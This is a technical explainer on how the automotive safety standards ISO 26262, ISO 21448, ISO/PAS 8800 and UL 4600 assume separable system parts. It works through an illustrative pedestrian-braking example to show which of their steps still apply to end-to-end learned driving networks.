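# Architectural assumptions in ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, and end-to-end learned driving models

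## What are the four standards, and what is an end-to-end driving model?

An automated driving system consists of sensors, computers and software that steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle in place of a human driver, for all or part of a journey. A company that builds one has to justify its claim that the system is acceptably safe, and four standards shape how engineers do this. ISO 26262 covers faults, while ISO 21448 covers functions that work as built but are still not good enough for the road. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence inside the vehicle, and UL 4600 covers the overall safety case for a product that operates without human supervision. The first three come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and the fourth comes from UL Standards & Engagement, a US standards publisher.

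All four standards assume, to different degrees, that engineers can trace a hazard to an identifiable part of the system, or to a requirement on its data, and can then specify and test that part or data. Some developers now train a single neural network to turn sensor data into a path for the car. Such a network may have no internal part that anyone can specify and test, and it is not obvious which steps in the standards still work in that case.

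### The four documents

ISO 26262, the oldest of the four standards, adapts a general industrial standard, IEC 61508, to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. The current second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has twelve parts. It covers malfunctions, which can come from a random chip failure or from a design mistake present in every car of the same design. It does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken. The standard sets out a development process from first concept to decommissioning, including the documents engineers produce. Where it lists a method, engineers can use a different one if they give a rationale that it reaches the same goal. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the process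 extends below the vehicle level and requires evidence about individual software components, including their safety requirements and the verification of single units.

A camera that is working correctly can still produce an image in which low sun hides a pedestrian. ISO 26262 offers little help with this hazard because nothing has failed. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which means an incomplete specification or a performance limit that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault. The low sun is a triggering condition, the circumstance that activates the insufficiency. ISO 21448 applies to driving automation from Level 1, where a system helps with steering or speed while the driver supervises, to Level 5, where the system drives everywhere by itself. ISO describes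 the document as an argument framework with guidance, but it also sets out a sequence of activities, from identifying hazards, through evaluating known and unknown scenarios, to observing cars in use.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the newest of the four. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), a type of ISO document with different approval criteria from a full International Standard. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that it prefers arguments to detailed rules because the applications are too varied, and the technology moves too fast, to specify in detail which process or product characteristics make the remaining risk low enough. Developers therefore have to build an assurance argument for each project. The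 document concentrates on machine learning in general, and ISO states that it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. End-to-end driving models are deep neural networks, so their developers get principles from the document but have to work out much of the application themselves.

Of the four standards, UL 4600 relies most on argument. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a claim-based safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who developed the standard with Underwriters Laboratories, presented this approach as a way to stay flexible while the technology changes quickly.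 The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), contains long lists of prompts, which are topics that a safety case ought to address. UL considers the lists incomplete by design and expects each team to add to them. The standard assumes that no human supervises the driving. Systems that a driver must watch at all times fall outside its main scope, though UL says that parts of the standard may be useful for them too.

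| Document | Issuer | Edition and status, December 2026 | Source of harm | Steps or argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | ISO | Second edition, December 2018; third edition in draft | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Mainly steps, with room for justified alternatives |
| ISO 21448 | ISO | First edition, June 2022; revision at an early stage | Functional insufficiencies, with no fault present | An argument framework, filled in through set activities |
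| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | First edition, December 2024; successor series planned | Errors and insufficient outputs of AI elements | Mainly an argument, supported by an AI safety life cycle |
| UL 4600 | UL Standards & Engagement | Third edition, March 2023; still the most recent in mid-2026 listings | Anything that makes an unsupervised autonomous product unsafe | An argument: the safety case |

The three ISO documents fit together. ISO 21448 uses the vocabulary of ISO 26262 and assumes that engineers handle faults under that standard. ISO 26262, according to ISO, assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses only departures from it. The boundary between the two standards is partly a convention. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but it separates them because the countermeasures differ.

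ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends ISO 26262 for AI malfunctions and ISO 21448 for AI insufficiencies. It contains no hazard analysis of its own; that is done at the vehicle level under the other two standards, or under a more specific document such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving systems. Its guidance is relevant where safety requirements can foreseeably be assigned to an AI element, either because the AI performs the function or because it serves as a safety mechanism for something else. Its scope also includes systems that ISO 21448 does not cover. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to tune its own performance comes under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because it doesn't need to be aware of the traffic around the car.

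*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), a paper published by the engineering society SAE, presents UL 4600 as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The paper describes those two standards as insufficient on their own for Levels 3 to 5, where the system does the driving under at least some conditions.

Much of this text is about to change. A twelve-week ballot on Part 8 of the draft third edition of ISO 26262 opened on 14 October 2026 and is due to close in early January 2027. Part 1, which contains the definitions that matter most for end-to-end models, was further behind, as ISO closed comments on a working draft in March 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put the release of the third edition in 2027. Work on a new draft of ISO 21448 began in July 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO also registered the first two parts of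 a full International Standard, ISO 8800, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 2 is to contain general requirements, and ISO expects later parts to refine them for specific methods such as machine learning. The German standards body, DIN, also lists a planned technical report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which was begun in June 2026. For now, developers have to work with the published editions in the table.

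### What counts as a part

ISO 26262 defines an item as the system, or combination of systems, that "implements a function or part of a function at the vehicle level", as quoted in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026). Engineers do the safety work on the item, and they can choose to draw its boundary narrowly. In the paper's example, the item is a perception module that takes in camera images and outputs detected objects. UL 4600 uses the term much more broadly, to include infrastructure, services and support processes whenever the item's safety depends on them.

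Everything inside an ISO 26262 item is an element. An element that relates at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator to one another can be a system. Components are the level below systems and consist of hardware parts or software units. A software unit is the smallest software component of an architecture that engineers can test by itself, according to the standard as quoted in *What is a software unit*, a post on the software developers' blog Coders Kitchen.

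ISO 26262 has two slightly different definitions of a component, and the difference matters for neural networks. Part 1, the vocabulary, defines a component as an element that is "logically or technically separable", while Part 10, the guidelines, has "logically and technically separable". Part 10 is informative only, and the other parts take precedence where they conflict with it, so the looser "or" applies. Under that definition, a whole trained driving network should qualify easily, because engineers can store it as a file, load it onto a processor and replace it with another. It is harder to determine whether anything inside the network qualifies.

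A requirement is a testable statement of what an element must do. Allocation means assigning a requirement to a particular element of the architecture, according to *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a manual page from the engineering software company Ansys. For example, a requirement to report pedestrians within a set time might go to the perception software, and the team responsible for that software must then fulfil the requirement and prove that it has done so.

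ISO 26262 defines an architecture as a representation of structure that permits "identification of building blocks, their boundaries and interfaces" and includes the allocation of requirements to those blocks. If a design has no identifiable blocks within its network, it has an architecture in this sense only down to the level of the whole network. The standard's process for deriving requirements on parts from a hazard assumes that there are blocks to which those requirements can be allocated.

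### Three kinds of driving system

In a modular stack, engineers develop perception, prediction, planning and control as separate elements and agree on what passes between them. Pavlitska and colleagues describe sensing, perception, planning and control as the standard pipeline and assume that a car at Level 3 or above uses it. Perception sends the planner a list of detected objects, or the camera image with a label on each region, such as road or person.

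Salako and Muhammad use a fuller version as their reference design. Its main channel takes in camera, radar and lidar data, satellite positioning, inertial measurements and maps. It combines these into a picture of the scene and finds objects, lanes, drivable space and traffic lights. Then it predicts how other road users will move, generates candidate trajectories and sets target values for the vehicle's controls. A second channel checks both the intermediate and final outputs, and a selector can approve the result, reject it or switch to a fallback that brings the car to a state of minimal risk.

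The main channel in Salako and Muhammad's design relies on machine learning, so the use of machine learning does not distinguish the design from an end-to-end model. The stack is modular because an engineer can read each element's output, specify what it should contain, and test one element with the rest disconnected.

A modular end-to-end model keeps the named stages, but developers join them into one network and train them together, so that an error in the final trajectory leads to corrections in planning, prediction and perception. The network still produces detected objects or predicted paths that engineers can read and score. However, the stages may also pass each other long vectors of numbers that have no assigned meaning, and the planning stage can depend on these as well as on the object list. A pedestrian may therefore affect the trajectory without being on the list, or be on the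 list and have no effect.

A monolithic model has no such stages. It takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or a set of control commands. The learned parameters in between have no specification of their own. The design documents don't show whether some of the network's layers behave like separate parts, but researchers can run experiments to find out.

Most deployed systems labelled "end-to-end" lie between these extremes. The label describes how developers trained the driving function more than the complete vehicle. A car can use one jointly trained network from camera to trajectory and still have conventional brake software and a separately developed safety layer that checks, limits or overrides the network's output. The difficulty is then confined to the network, although the network handles most of the driving.

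### A pedestrian at 25 metres

An example helps show the differences. A driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when its sensors first register a pedestrian standing in its path 25 m ahead. The brakes slow the car at a constant 8 m/s², which ignores the short time that real brakes need to build up force. All the figures are illustrative.

The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

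13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 12.1 m

That leaves 25 − 12.1 = 12.9 m for everything that has to happen before the brakes engage. At 13.9 m/s, the car covers this distance in 0.93 s. If braking starts 0.2 s too late, the car is still moving at roughly 24 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

Suppose a car does not brake in time. If a memory fault corrupted the camera image, ISO 26262 applies. If the hardware and software worked as designed but low sun caused the failure, ISO 21448 applies. If the network was trained on too few examples of pedestrians in dark clothing, both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply. In all three cases, the developer would have to explain under UL 4600 why the safety case did not anticipate the failure.

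When a car fails to slow for a pedestrian, how much an investigator can learn depends on the architecture. The logs of a modular stack show whether and when the pedestrian appeared in the object list, what path the prediction element output, and whether the planner commanded braking. A modular end-to-end model leaves similar logs, but the trajectory may not have depended on the outputs they record. A monolithic model leaves only the sensor recording and a trajectory that did not slow the car.

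The requirement "begin braking within 0.93 s" applies to the whole car, and a test team can check it on a track without knowing anything about the software. The requirement "report the pedestrian to the planner early enough to leave time for the remaining steps" applies to a perception element, and checking it requires an interface where the element's output can be measured. The four standards contain steps of both kinds, often within the same clause. How much of each standard can still be applied to an end-to-end model depends on which of its steps require separable parts.

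## How does ISO 26262 turn a hazard into requirements on parts?

ISO 26262 organizes its work along the V-model. Engineers begin at the top left of the V with the function of the whole vehicle and write increasingly detailed requirements until they reach individual pieces of hardware and software. They then build the pieces and work up the right side, joining them step by step and testing each assembly against the requirements written at the same level. Part 3 of the standard covers the concept phase at the top, Part 4 the system, Part 5 the hardware and Part 6 the software.

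A team that claims compliance has to meet every requirement, with two exceptions in Part 4. The team can show that a requirement does not apply to its project, or it can justify not meeting the requirement and have someone evaluate the justification.

### Rating the hazard

The team first defines the item. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes this step as marking out where ISO 26262 will apply. In the pedestrian example, the item is the driverless car's complete driving function, from sensors to brakes.

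In the next step, the hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers list the ways the item could malfunction and combine each one with the driving situations in which it could do harm. They rate each combination, called a hazardous event, on three scales. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure rates how common the driving situation is, from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0, for events that people can generally control, to C3, for events that are difficult or impossible to control.

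The three ratings together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorous the development has to be. The table that converts ratings into ASILs is behind ISO's paywall, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces it to a sum:

S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A

If the sum is 6 or less, or any scale is rated zero, the event gets no ASIL. It is rated QM (quality management), and ordinary development practice is enough.

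One example of a hazardous event is a driverless car failing to brake for a pedestrian in town traffic. An impact at 50 km/h can kill, so severity is S3. Driving near pedestrians is routine in a town, so exposure is E4. No one is at the wheel, so controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. If a supervising driver could usually brake in time, a team might justify C2 or C1, which would lower the result to ASIL C or B.

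Driverless cars lose most of this reduction. *On the Application of ISO 26262* expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 generally from Level 3 upwards, and *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) rates every hazardous event of a fully automated vehicle C3. By the sum rule, an event with severity S3 then gets at least ASIL A, even in the rarest situations the standard counts.

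*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that the controllability classes assume an attentive driver and cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. It proposes rating the system's own fallback capability and how well other road users can anticipate the car instead. Its definition of controllability mentions only the driver, but ISO's covers "the persons involved", who can include people near the vehicle, so a team may already consider whether a pedestrian could jump clear. Few teams could rely on that when an unbraked car covers 25 m in 1.8 s. The drawback of counting the fallback is that the rating would depend on part of the system being assessed, and that part would need its own safety requirement.

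The exposure rating depends on how finely the team divides up the situations. If an engineer narrows "driving in town" to "driving in town at night, in rain, with a pedestrian in dark clothing" and rates it E2, the sum falls to 8 and the missing braking is rated ASIL B, although the car is no safer. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) warns against dividing situations too finely for this reason, and notes that a safety goal takes the highest ASIL found in any of its situations. Because the ratings rest on judgement, the engineering society SAE publishes a recommended practice, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), with example results for collision hazards.

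The team then writes a safety goal for each hazardous event above QM, although one goal can cover several similar events. Here the goal could be "the car shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its path", with ASIL D. In the example of 50 km/h and 25 m, the car has 0.93 s before full braking must begin. Nothing so far depends on what is inside the item, so a team could write the same safety goal, with the same ASIL, for a modular stack or a monolithic model.

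### Dividing 0.93 seconds

In the next step, the functional safety concept, engineers derive functional safety requirements from each safety goal and allocate them to elements of the architecture. For example, in a study of a generic lane-centring system, the US road safety agency NHTSA (2018) derived 47 functional safety requirements from five vehicle-level safety goals.

Suppose the driverless car has a modular stack like the one in Salako and Muhammad's reference design, grouped here into perception, planning and actuation. The team could divide the time as follows (the figures are illustrative).

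| Element | Requirement allocated to it | Time limit | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Report a pedestrian in the car's path to the planner | 0.50 s | 6.9 m |
| Planning | Turn the report into a braking command | 0.15 s | 2.1 m |
| Actuation | Bring the brakes to full force after the command | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
| Reserve | Held back for delays between elements | 0.08 s | 1.1 m |
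| Whole item | Reach full braking for the pedestrian | 0.93 s | 12.9 m |

The actuation row now includes the time brakes need to build up force, which the earlier braking calculation left out. Assuming the car does not slow down at all during those 0.20 s is conservative.

All three elements inherit ASIL D because the ASIL passes from the safety goal to the requirements derived from it (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). Dividing the work between them does not lower any element's rating, because they form a chain and a failure in any of them leaves the car without timely braking.

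However, a change to the architecture can lower ratings. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) describes a vehicle for motorway roadworks. Its safety goal against unintended steering initially put high ratings on perception, control logic and actuators. The engineers then separated unintended steering within the specified range from steering beyond it. The ASIL D rating moved to a limit on the steering angle, and the original goal fell to ASIL B. They could do this only because they could specify the limit separately from the rest of the system.

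Functional safety requirements state what an element has to do. At the system level, under Part 4, engineers work out how it will do so, in the form of technical safety requirements, and allocate these to hardware and software. They also specify the interface between the two. In the example, the car's camera could deliver ten images a second, with three technical requirements inside the perception budget:

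- The camera hardware delivers each image within 0.05 s.
- The detection software finds any pedestrians in an image within 0.10 s.
- The tracking software reports a pedestrian within 0.05 s of the third consecutive detection.

The third image arrives 0.20 s after the first, so the report reaches the planner after 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40 s, with 0.10 s to spare. Requiring three detections serves another safety goal, which is to avoid needless hard braking in front of following traffic. But if the detector misses the pedestrian in the second image, the count restarts and the report arrives at 0.60 s. Full braking then begins after 0.95 s at the earliest, which is too late even if the team uses the whole reserve.

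An engineer can follow this chain in both directions. The 0.10 s limit on the detection software comes from the perception budget, which comes from the safety goal. The first edition of ISO 26262 defined allocation, with a note that allocation should not divide one indivisible requirement into several, but that engineers may trace a system-level requirement to several lower-level ones. The second edition drops that definition and, as a comparison published by ISO shows, changes the definition of an architecture to mention the allocation of requirements instead of functions.

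The allocation also divides the work between companies. If one supplier provides the camera software and another the brakes, the carmaker signs a development interface agreement with each of them. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a glossary of the standard's terms, this agreement specifies who is responsible for which activities, evidence and documents. A supplier can accept responsibility for the limit of 0.10 s per image because it applies to something the supplier builds and can test.

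### Software components and units

Part 6 continues the breakdown of requirements within the software. ISO (2018) lists its steps as software safety requirements, architectural design, unit design and implementation, unit verification, integration, and testing of the embedded software. Engineers allocate the software safety requirements to components of the software architecture. In the example, the detection component might contain separate units to correct the image, find candidate pedestrians and remove duplicates. A test engineer can feed each unit stored inputs on a bench and compare the outputs with its specification.

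The standard's design principles are meant to keep these pieces manageable. The architecture should be hierarchical, so that perception contains detection and tracking, and detection contains its units. Components should be small, with high cohesion (everything inside a component serves one purpose) and loose coupling (components depend on each other as little as possible). The tracking software, for example, should need only a list of time-stamped positions and should work the same way if a different detector supplies the list. Salay and colleagues argue that such a decomposition makes a complex system easier for human assessors to understand and lets analysts use formal methods that draw conclusions about the whole from results about its components.

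These preferences are older than ISO 26262. *Software Metrics ISO 26262 IEC 61508*, a page from exida, a company that assesses safety-related systems, notes that both standards highly recommend a modular approach. IEC 61508, the parent standard, highly recommends limits on module size and fully defined interfaces at all four of its integrity levels.

The ASIL determines how many of these measures a team needs. In its table on error handling, which Salay and colleagues reproduce, the first edition makes no recommendation for or against independent parallel redundancy at ASIL A and B, recommends it at ASIL C, and highly recommends it at ASIL D. Part 6 does not set a permitted failure rate for software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) summarises Part 6's principle as the claim that adequate rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to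 an acceptable level.

Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the first edition. By their categories, 34 concern the design, verification and testing of units, and another 38 concern the architecture or the integration of components. Eight are coding guidelines, and only three belong to the final check of the embedded software against its safety requirements. A team could still apply some of the unit methods to a very large unit, so the count overstates how many methods would fail if the software weren't divided into small parts. But it does show that most of the evidence Part 6 requires comes from work on units, architecture and integration.

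### Splitting a requirement between redundant elements

An ASIL D requirement is expensive to meet, and engineers can reduce the burden with ASIL decomposition. They assign redundant requirements to two sufficiently independent elements, either of which can satisfy the original requirement, and develop each element to a lower ASIL. The clause in Part 9 that lists the permitted combinations is paywalled. In the form in which engineers usually cite them, they are:

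| Original ASIL | Permitted decompositions |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D); B(D) + B(D); D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C); C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B); B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the safety goal. One way to remember the combinations is to count QM as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, so that each pair adds up to the original level.

The car in the example could have two pedestrian detectors, one based on a camera and one on lidar, and brake if either reports a pedestrian. Each detector might then carry a B(D) requirement instead of D. Perception and planning cannot split a rating like this, because a perfect planner does not help when perception has missed the pedestrian. With D(D) and QM(D), one element carries the full requirement and the other carries none of it. Developers use this option to put a simple monitor beside a complex driving function.

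Decomposition has limits even when the elements are redundant. ISO's definition excludes requirements on random hardware failures, and confirmation measures, such as audits and independent reviews, stay at the level of the safety goal. The two detectors in the example also increase the risk of unnecessary braking, since a false detection by either one is enough to trigger the brakes. The team therefore has to check the decomposition against its other safety goals.

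Elements are independent only if they are free of two kinds of dependent failure. In a cascading failure, one element fails and causes another to fail. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause disables both directly. ISO gives the example of a system that compares the readings of two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system does not detect the fault. Two pedestrian detectors could both fail because they share a power supply or a clock, or because their developers trained them on data with the same labelling mistakes.

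Even a small share of common failures can make it much more likely that both detectors fail together. Suppose each detector's hardware has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. If 1% of each detector's failures come from a shared power supply that disables both, the chance is about 1 in a million, roughly a hundred times higher. Engineers look for shared causes like this in a dependent failure analysis.

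Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, try to apply decomposition to a neural network. In their concept, each kind of sensor has its own encoder, a part of the network that turns raw data into internal features, and the network then fuses the features. They compare the separate encoders to redundant subsystems but leave verifying that the encoders are independent to future work. The implementation they outline makes independence harder to verify, because it projects the lidar data onto the camera image and passes both through one image encoder, so a fault in that encoder would affect both sensors' data.

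Freedom from interference is a weaker condition than independence because it requires only that no cascading failure between elements can violate a safety requirement. Engineers need it when elements with different ratings share resources. If QM entertainment software runs on the same processor as ASIL D braking software, a memory error in the entertainment software could overwrite the braking software's data. The team has to prevent such interference, for example with memory protection and reserved processing time, or else develop the entertainment software to ASIL D as well. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety-Critical IP and SoCs* describes partitioning as a suitable way to prevent interference on a chip, where a fault inside one block must be detectable, or its effects containable, before it reaches the next. Engineers cannot place such a barrier without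 a boundary between the blocks.

### Following a failure through the architecture

Engineers use two main methods to check whether part failures could violate a safety goal. Fault tree analysis works from the top down, starting with an unwanted event, such as "no full braking within 0.93 s", and tracing its possible causes. In the example, late perception, late planning or weak brakes could each cause this event, so an OR gate joins the three branches to it. Under perception, an AND gate joins the two detectors because both have to miss the pedestrian. Failure of the shared power supply appears as a single event that bypasses the AND gate.

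Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. An engineer lists how each element could fail and traces each failure's effect on the vehicle. For instance, the detection software might freeze and keep sending its last list of objects. If that list was empty, the planner would treat the road as clear and keep driving. The engineer can then require the planner to reject any list older than 0.2 s, so the analysis produces requirements on parts as well as checking them.

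Both methods use the architecture to identify what can fail and the paths along which failures spread. If the driving software appears as a single block, the fault tree has one branch labelled "driving software does not command braking", and the FMEA has one row with the same content. Both entries are correct but give an engineer little idea of what to change. Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* notes that qualitative analyses suit software best, while quantitative ones rely on hardware failure rates.

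Some teams add systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands as well as failed components. NHTSA used it alongside FMEA in the lane-centring study. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262* gives an example of an unsafe command: the driving platform does not provide a valid trajectory to the motion controller while the vehicle is going too fast on a highway. STPA needs a diagram of controllers and the commands between them, but the diagram can be coarse. An end-to-end model that outputs a trajectory would fit in the driving platform's box.

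### Back up to the vehicle

On the right-hand side of the V, engineers verify the software units, combine them into components, and test the complete embedded software against its safety requirements. Under Part 4, they then integrate hardware with software, assemble the system, and install the item in a vehicle. At each stage, they test for errors that were invisible one level below. For example, the camera might meet its 0.05 s limit and the detector its 0.10 s limit, while a queue between them adds 0.2 s.

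The last step is safety validation, in which the team provides evidence that the vehicle achieves its safety goals. For the pedestrian goal, the team could send a test car toward a dummy at 50 km/h, inject faults into the car's sensors or computers, and record when braking begins. Like the safety goal, this test applies to the whole vehicle.

The table below groups the steps by what they require. Sensors, computers and brakes are separable in any car, so a team can carry out some of the steps in the lower half between those elements even if the driving software is a single block.

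| Step | Part | Needs | What engineers work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item definition | 3 | Item only | The boundary of the vehicle function |
| Hazard analysis and ASIL | 3 | Item only | Behaviour of the vehicle in traffic |
| Safety goals | 3 | Item only | The vehicle function as a whole |
| Vehicle integration tests | 4 | Item only | The finished item installed in a vehicle |
| Safety validation | 4 | Item only | The vehicle, measured against its safety goals |
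| Functional safety requirements | 3 | Separable parts | Elements such as perception, planning and actuation |
| Technical safety requirements | 4 | Separable parts | Hardware, software and the interfaces between them |
| ASIL decomposition | 9 | Separable parts | Redundant elements with sufficient independence |
| Freedom from interference | 9 | Separable parts | Elements that share a processor, memory or power |
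| Fault tree analysis and FMEA | 9 | Separable parts | Failure modes and the connections between elements |
| Software architectural design | 6 | Separable parts | Components inside the software |
| Unit design and verification | 6 | Separable parts | Units that engineers can test alone |
| Software integration | 6 | Separable parts | Interfaces between finished units and components |
| Embedded software testing | 6 | Separable parts, but none inside the software | The complete software on its target hardware |

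## What is left of ISO 26262 when one network does all the driving?

Choosing a monolithic model leaves the safety goals and their ASILs unchanged, but most of Part 6 of ISO 26262 concerns what is inside the software. In 2017, Salay and colleagues examined how Part 6 applies to software built with machine learning and concluded that end-to-end learning conflicts with the standard's assumptions.

### The argument against end-to-end learning

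Their example was a neural network that Bojarski and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia had presented in 2016. It produced steering commands from raw sensor data, with no separate lane detection or path planning.

ISO 26262 describes a software architecture as a hierarchy of interacting components. This hierarchy has to be stable, so if engineers allocate a requirement to a lane detector, there must still be a lane detector after the next software update.

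The next premise is that end-to-end training removes the level of software units. Salay and colleagues use "unit" to mean a distinct component that someone can develop independently of the architecture. They do not count a region of a trained network that behaves like a lane detector, because the region emerged during training and a slightly different training set could change it arbitrarily. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question. The network's layers do not qualify either, because training supplies the driving function and the layers only execute it.

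The paper concludes that ISO 26262 should allow machine learning only in individual components, but its detailed recommendation is only that the standard should not encourage end-to-end use.

Salay and colleagues also raise an objection about data, citing Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who found that end-to-end training sometimes needs exponentially more examples than training a system with a programmed architecture. This makes an adequate training set harder to obtain, but it does not conflict with any particular clause of the standard.

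### What the review of Part 6 counted

Salay and colleagues also reviewed 75 development techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to units. The later count of 83 includes eight coding guidelines. They sorted the unit techniques by whether a team could use them on a learned component directly, after some adaptation, or not at all.

Boundary-value analysis applies directly because it needs only inputs and outputs. A walk-through, in which reviewers follow the code step by step, needs adapting because no one can read a network's weights that way. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a network. About 40% of the 34 techniques (roughly 14) did not apply at all. Many of the highly recommended techniques applied directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

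The review assumed that programmers had written the architecture and that learned components sat inside it. The 40% figure therefore does not describe an end-to-end model, and the other 41 techniques are also in question for such a model. By the 2018 report's categories, 28 of these are for describing, designing and verifying the architecture or for integrating its components. A team can still apply them to the software around a monolithic model, but they provide no evidence about how the model makes driving decisions. Another ten detect or handle errors, and several of these work from outside the network, such as checking that a trajectory stays within physical limits. The last three test the finished embedded software.

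These counts refer to the 2011 first edition of Part 6, which ISO has withdrawn. The current edition's method tables are behind ISO's paywall, but ISO's list of clauses still covers architectural design, then units, then integration.

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki extended the review to every requirement in Part 6, again leaving out end-to-end systems. They identified two obstacles. Developers often cannot write a complete specification for a learned component, and people cannot interpret what it has learned. They also estimated how many of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable in each case, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones.

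| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A monolithic driving model usually has both problems. The report has no score for this combination, but a method that fails because of either problem also fails when both are present, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods could remain.

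Salay and Czarnecki also propose new requirements, one of which would let a team use machine learning only after checking that ordinary programming could not meet the safety requirement. In their example, engineers can program "detect obstacles within 10 meters" with suitable sensors and signal processing, but they cannot fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" because no one can list every condition that makes something a pedestrian. An end-to-end model learns both tasks together, so it would be hard to justify under this rule.

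Where learning is necessary, the team would write the strongest partial specification it can, such as a maximum height for pedestrians, along with requirements on the data. It would also have to analyse why each test passed or failed. For example, a car that stops when there is a dummy on a zebra crossing may have reacted to the stripes. In a modular stack, an engineer can look for the dummy in the object list. A monolithic model has no such list, so the engineer would need to repeat the test without the crossing or use a method that estimates which parts of the image affected the output.

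### Treating the whole network as one unit

A developer could reply that a monolithic model is one large software unit. ISO 26262 defines a unit by whether engineers can test it by itself, while Salay and colleagues rely on whether someone can develop it independently. A complete driving network meets the ISO definition, since engineers can feed it recorded sensor data and examine the trajectory. The standard's vocabulary also allows a component to consist of a single software unit. Under these definitions, a model trained end to end still has a unit level, with one unit as large as the driving function.

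Salay and colleagues anticipated this possibility. They described a single-component architecture as an extreme case that the standard's modularity principles are meant to prevent. The reply is therefore consistent with the definitions, but many of the requirements based on them lose their purpose.

| Requirement | What the team can do with one large unit | Evidence about the driving function |
|---|---|---|
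| Requirements-based testing | Replay sensor data and check the trajectory | Useful, as far as the requirements go |
| Interface and resource tests | Check formats, memory use and running time | Useful, but not about driving decisions |
| Fault injection | Corrupt inputs or weights and observe the output | Useful for the effects of faults |
| Limited component size | Measure the network, with no agreed limit to compare it with | None |
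| High cohesion | Declare that the unit has one purpose, driving | None |
| Integration testing | Test the network with the surrounding software | None about how perception and planning interact |
| Fault location | Trace a wrong trajectory to the network | Very little |

The size limit is the clearest example of the problem. The program that runs a network can be short and well structured, even though the network has hundreds of millions of weights. If the team counts lines of code, the unit easily meets the limit, but the count doesn't measure the complexity of the driving behaviour. The cohesion requirement is just as easy to meet on paper, because a team could call any program cohesive if it described the program's purpose broadly enough.

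A single unit also takes on the highest ASIL of all the requirements allocated to it. Salay and Czarnecki describe an object detector that outputs both the position and the class of each object. If only the position matters for safety, developers can apply less rigour to the classification. They cannot do the same for parts of a monolithic model because they cannot show which weights are irrelevant to the ASIL D requirement.

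Testing the unit alone is possible but hard to complete. Salay and Czarnecki read the standard as treating every failure on a known test case as serious, at every ASIL, because developers can in principle eliminate all software errors on known inputs. Suppose a network fails 20 of 10,000 test scenes. In conventional software, developers would fix the bug behind each failure, but with a network they would usually add training data and retrain. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so the team has to rerun all 10,000 scenes, and some that passed before may now fail. In a modular stack, a retrained detector also needs new tests, but the team can reuse much of the evidence for the planner if the interface between them is unchanged.

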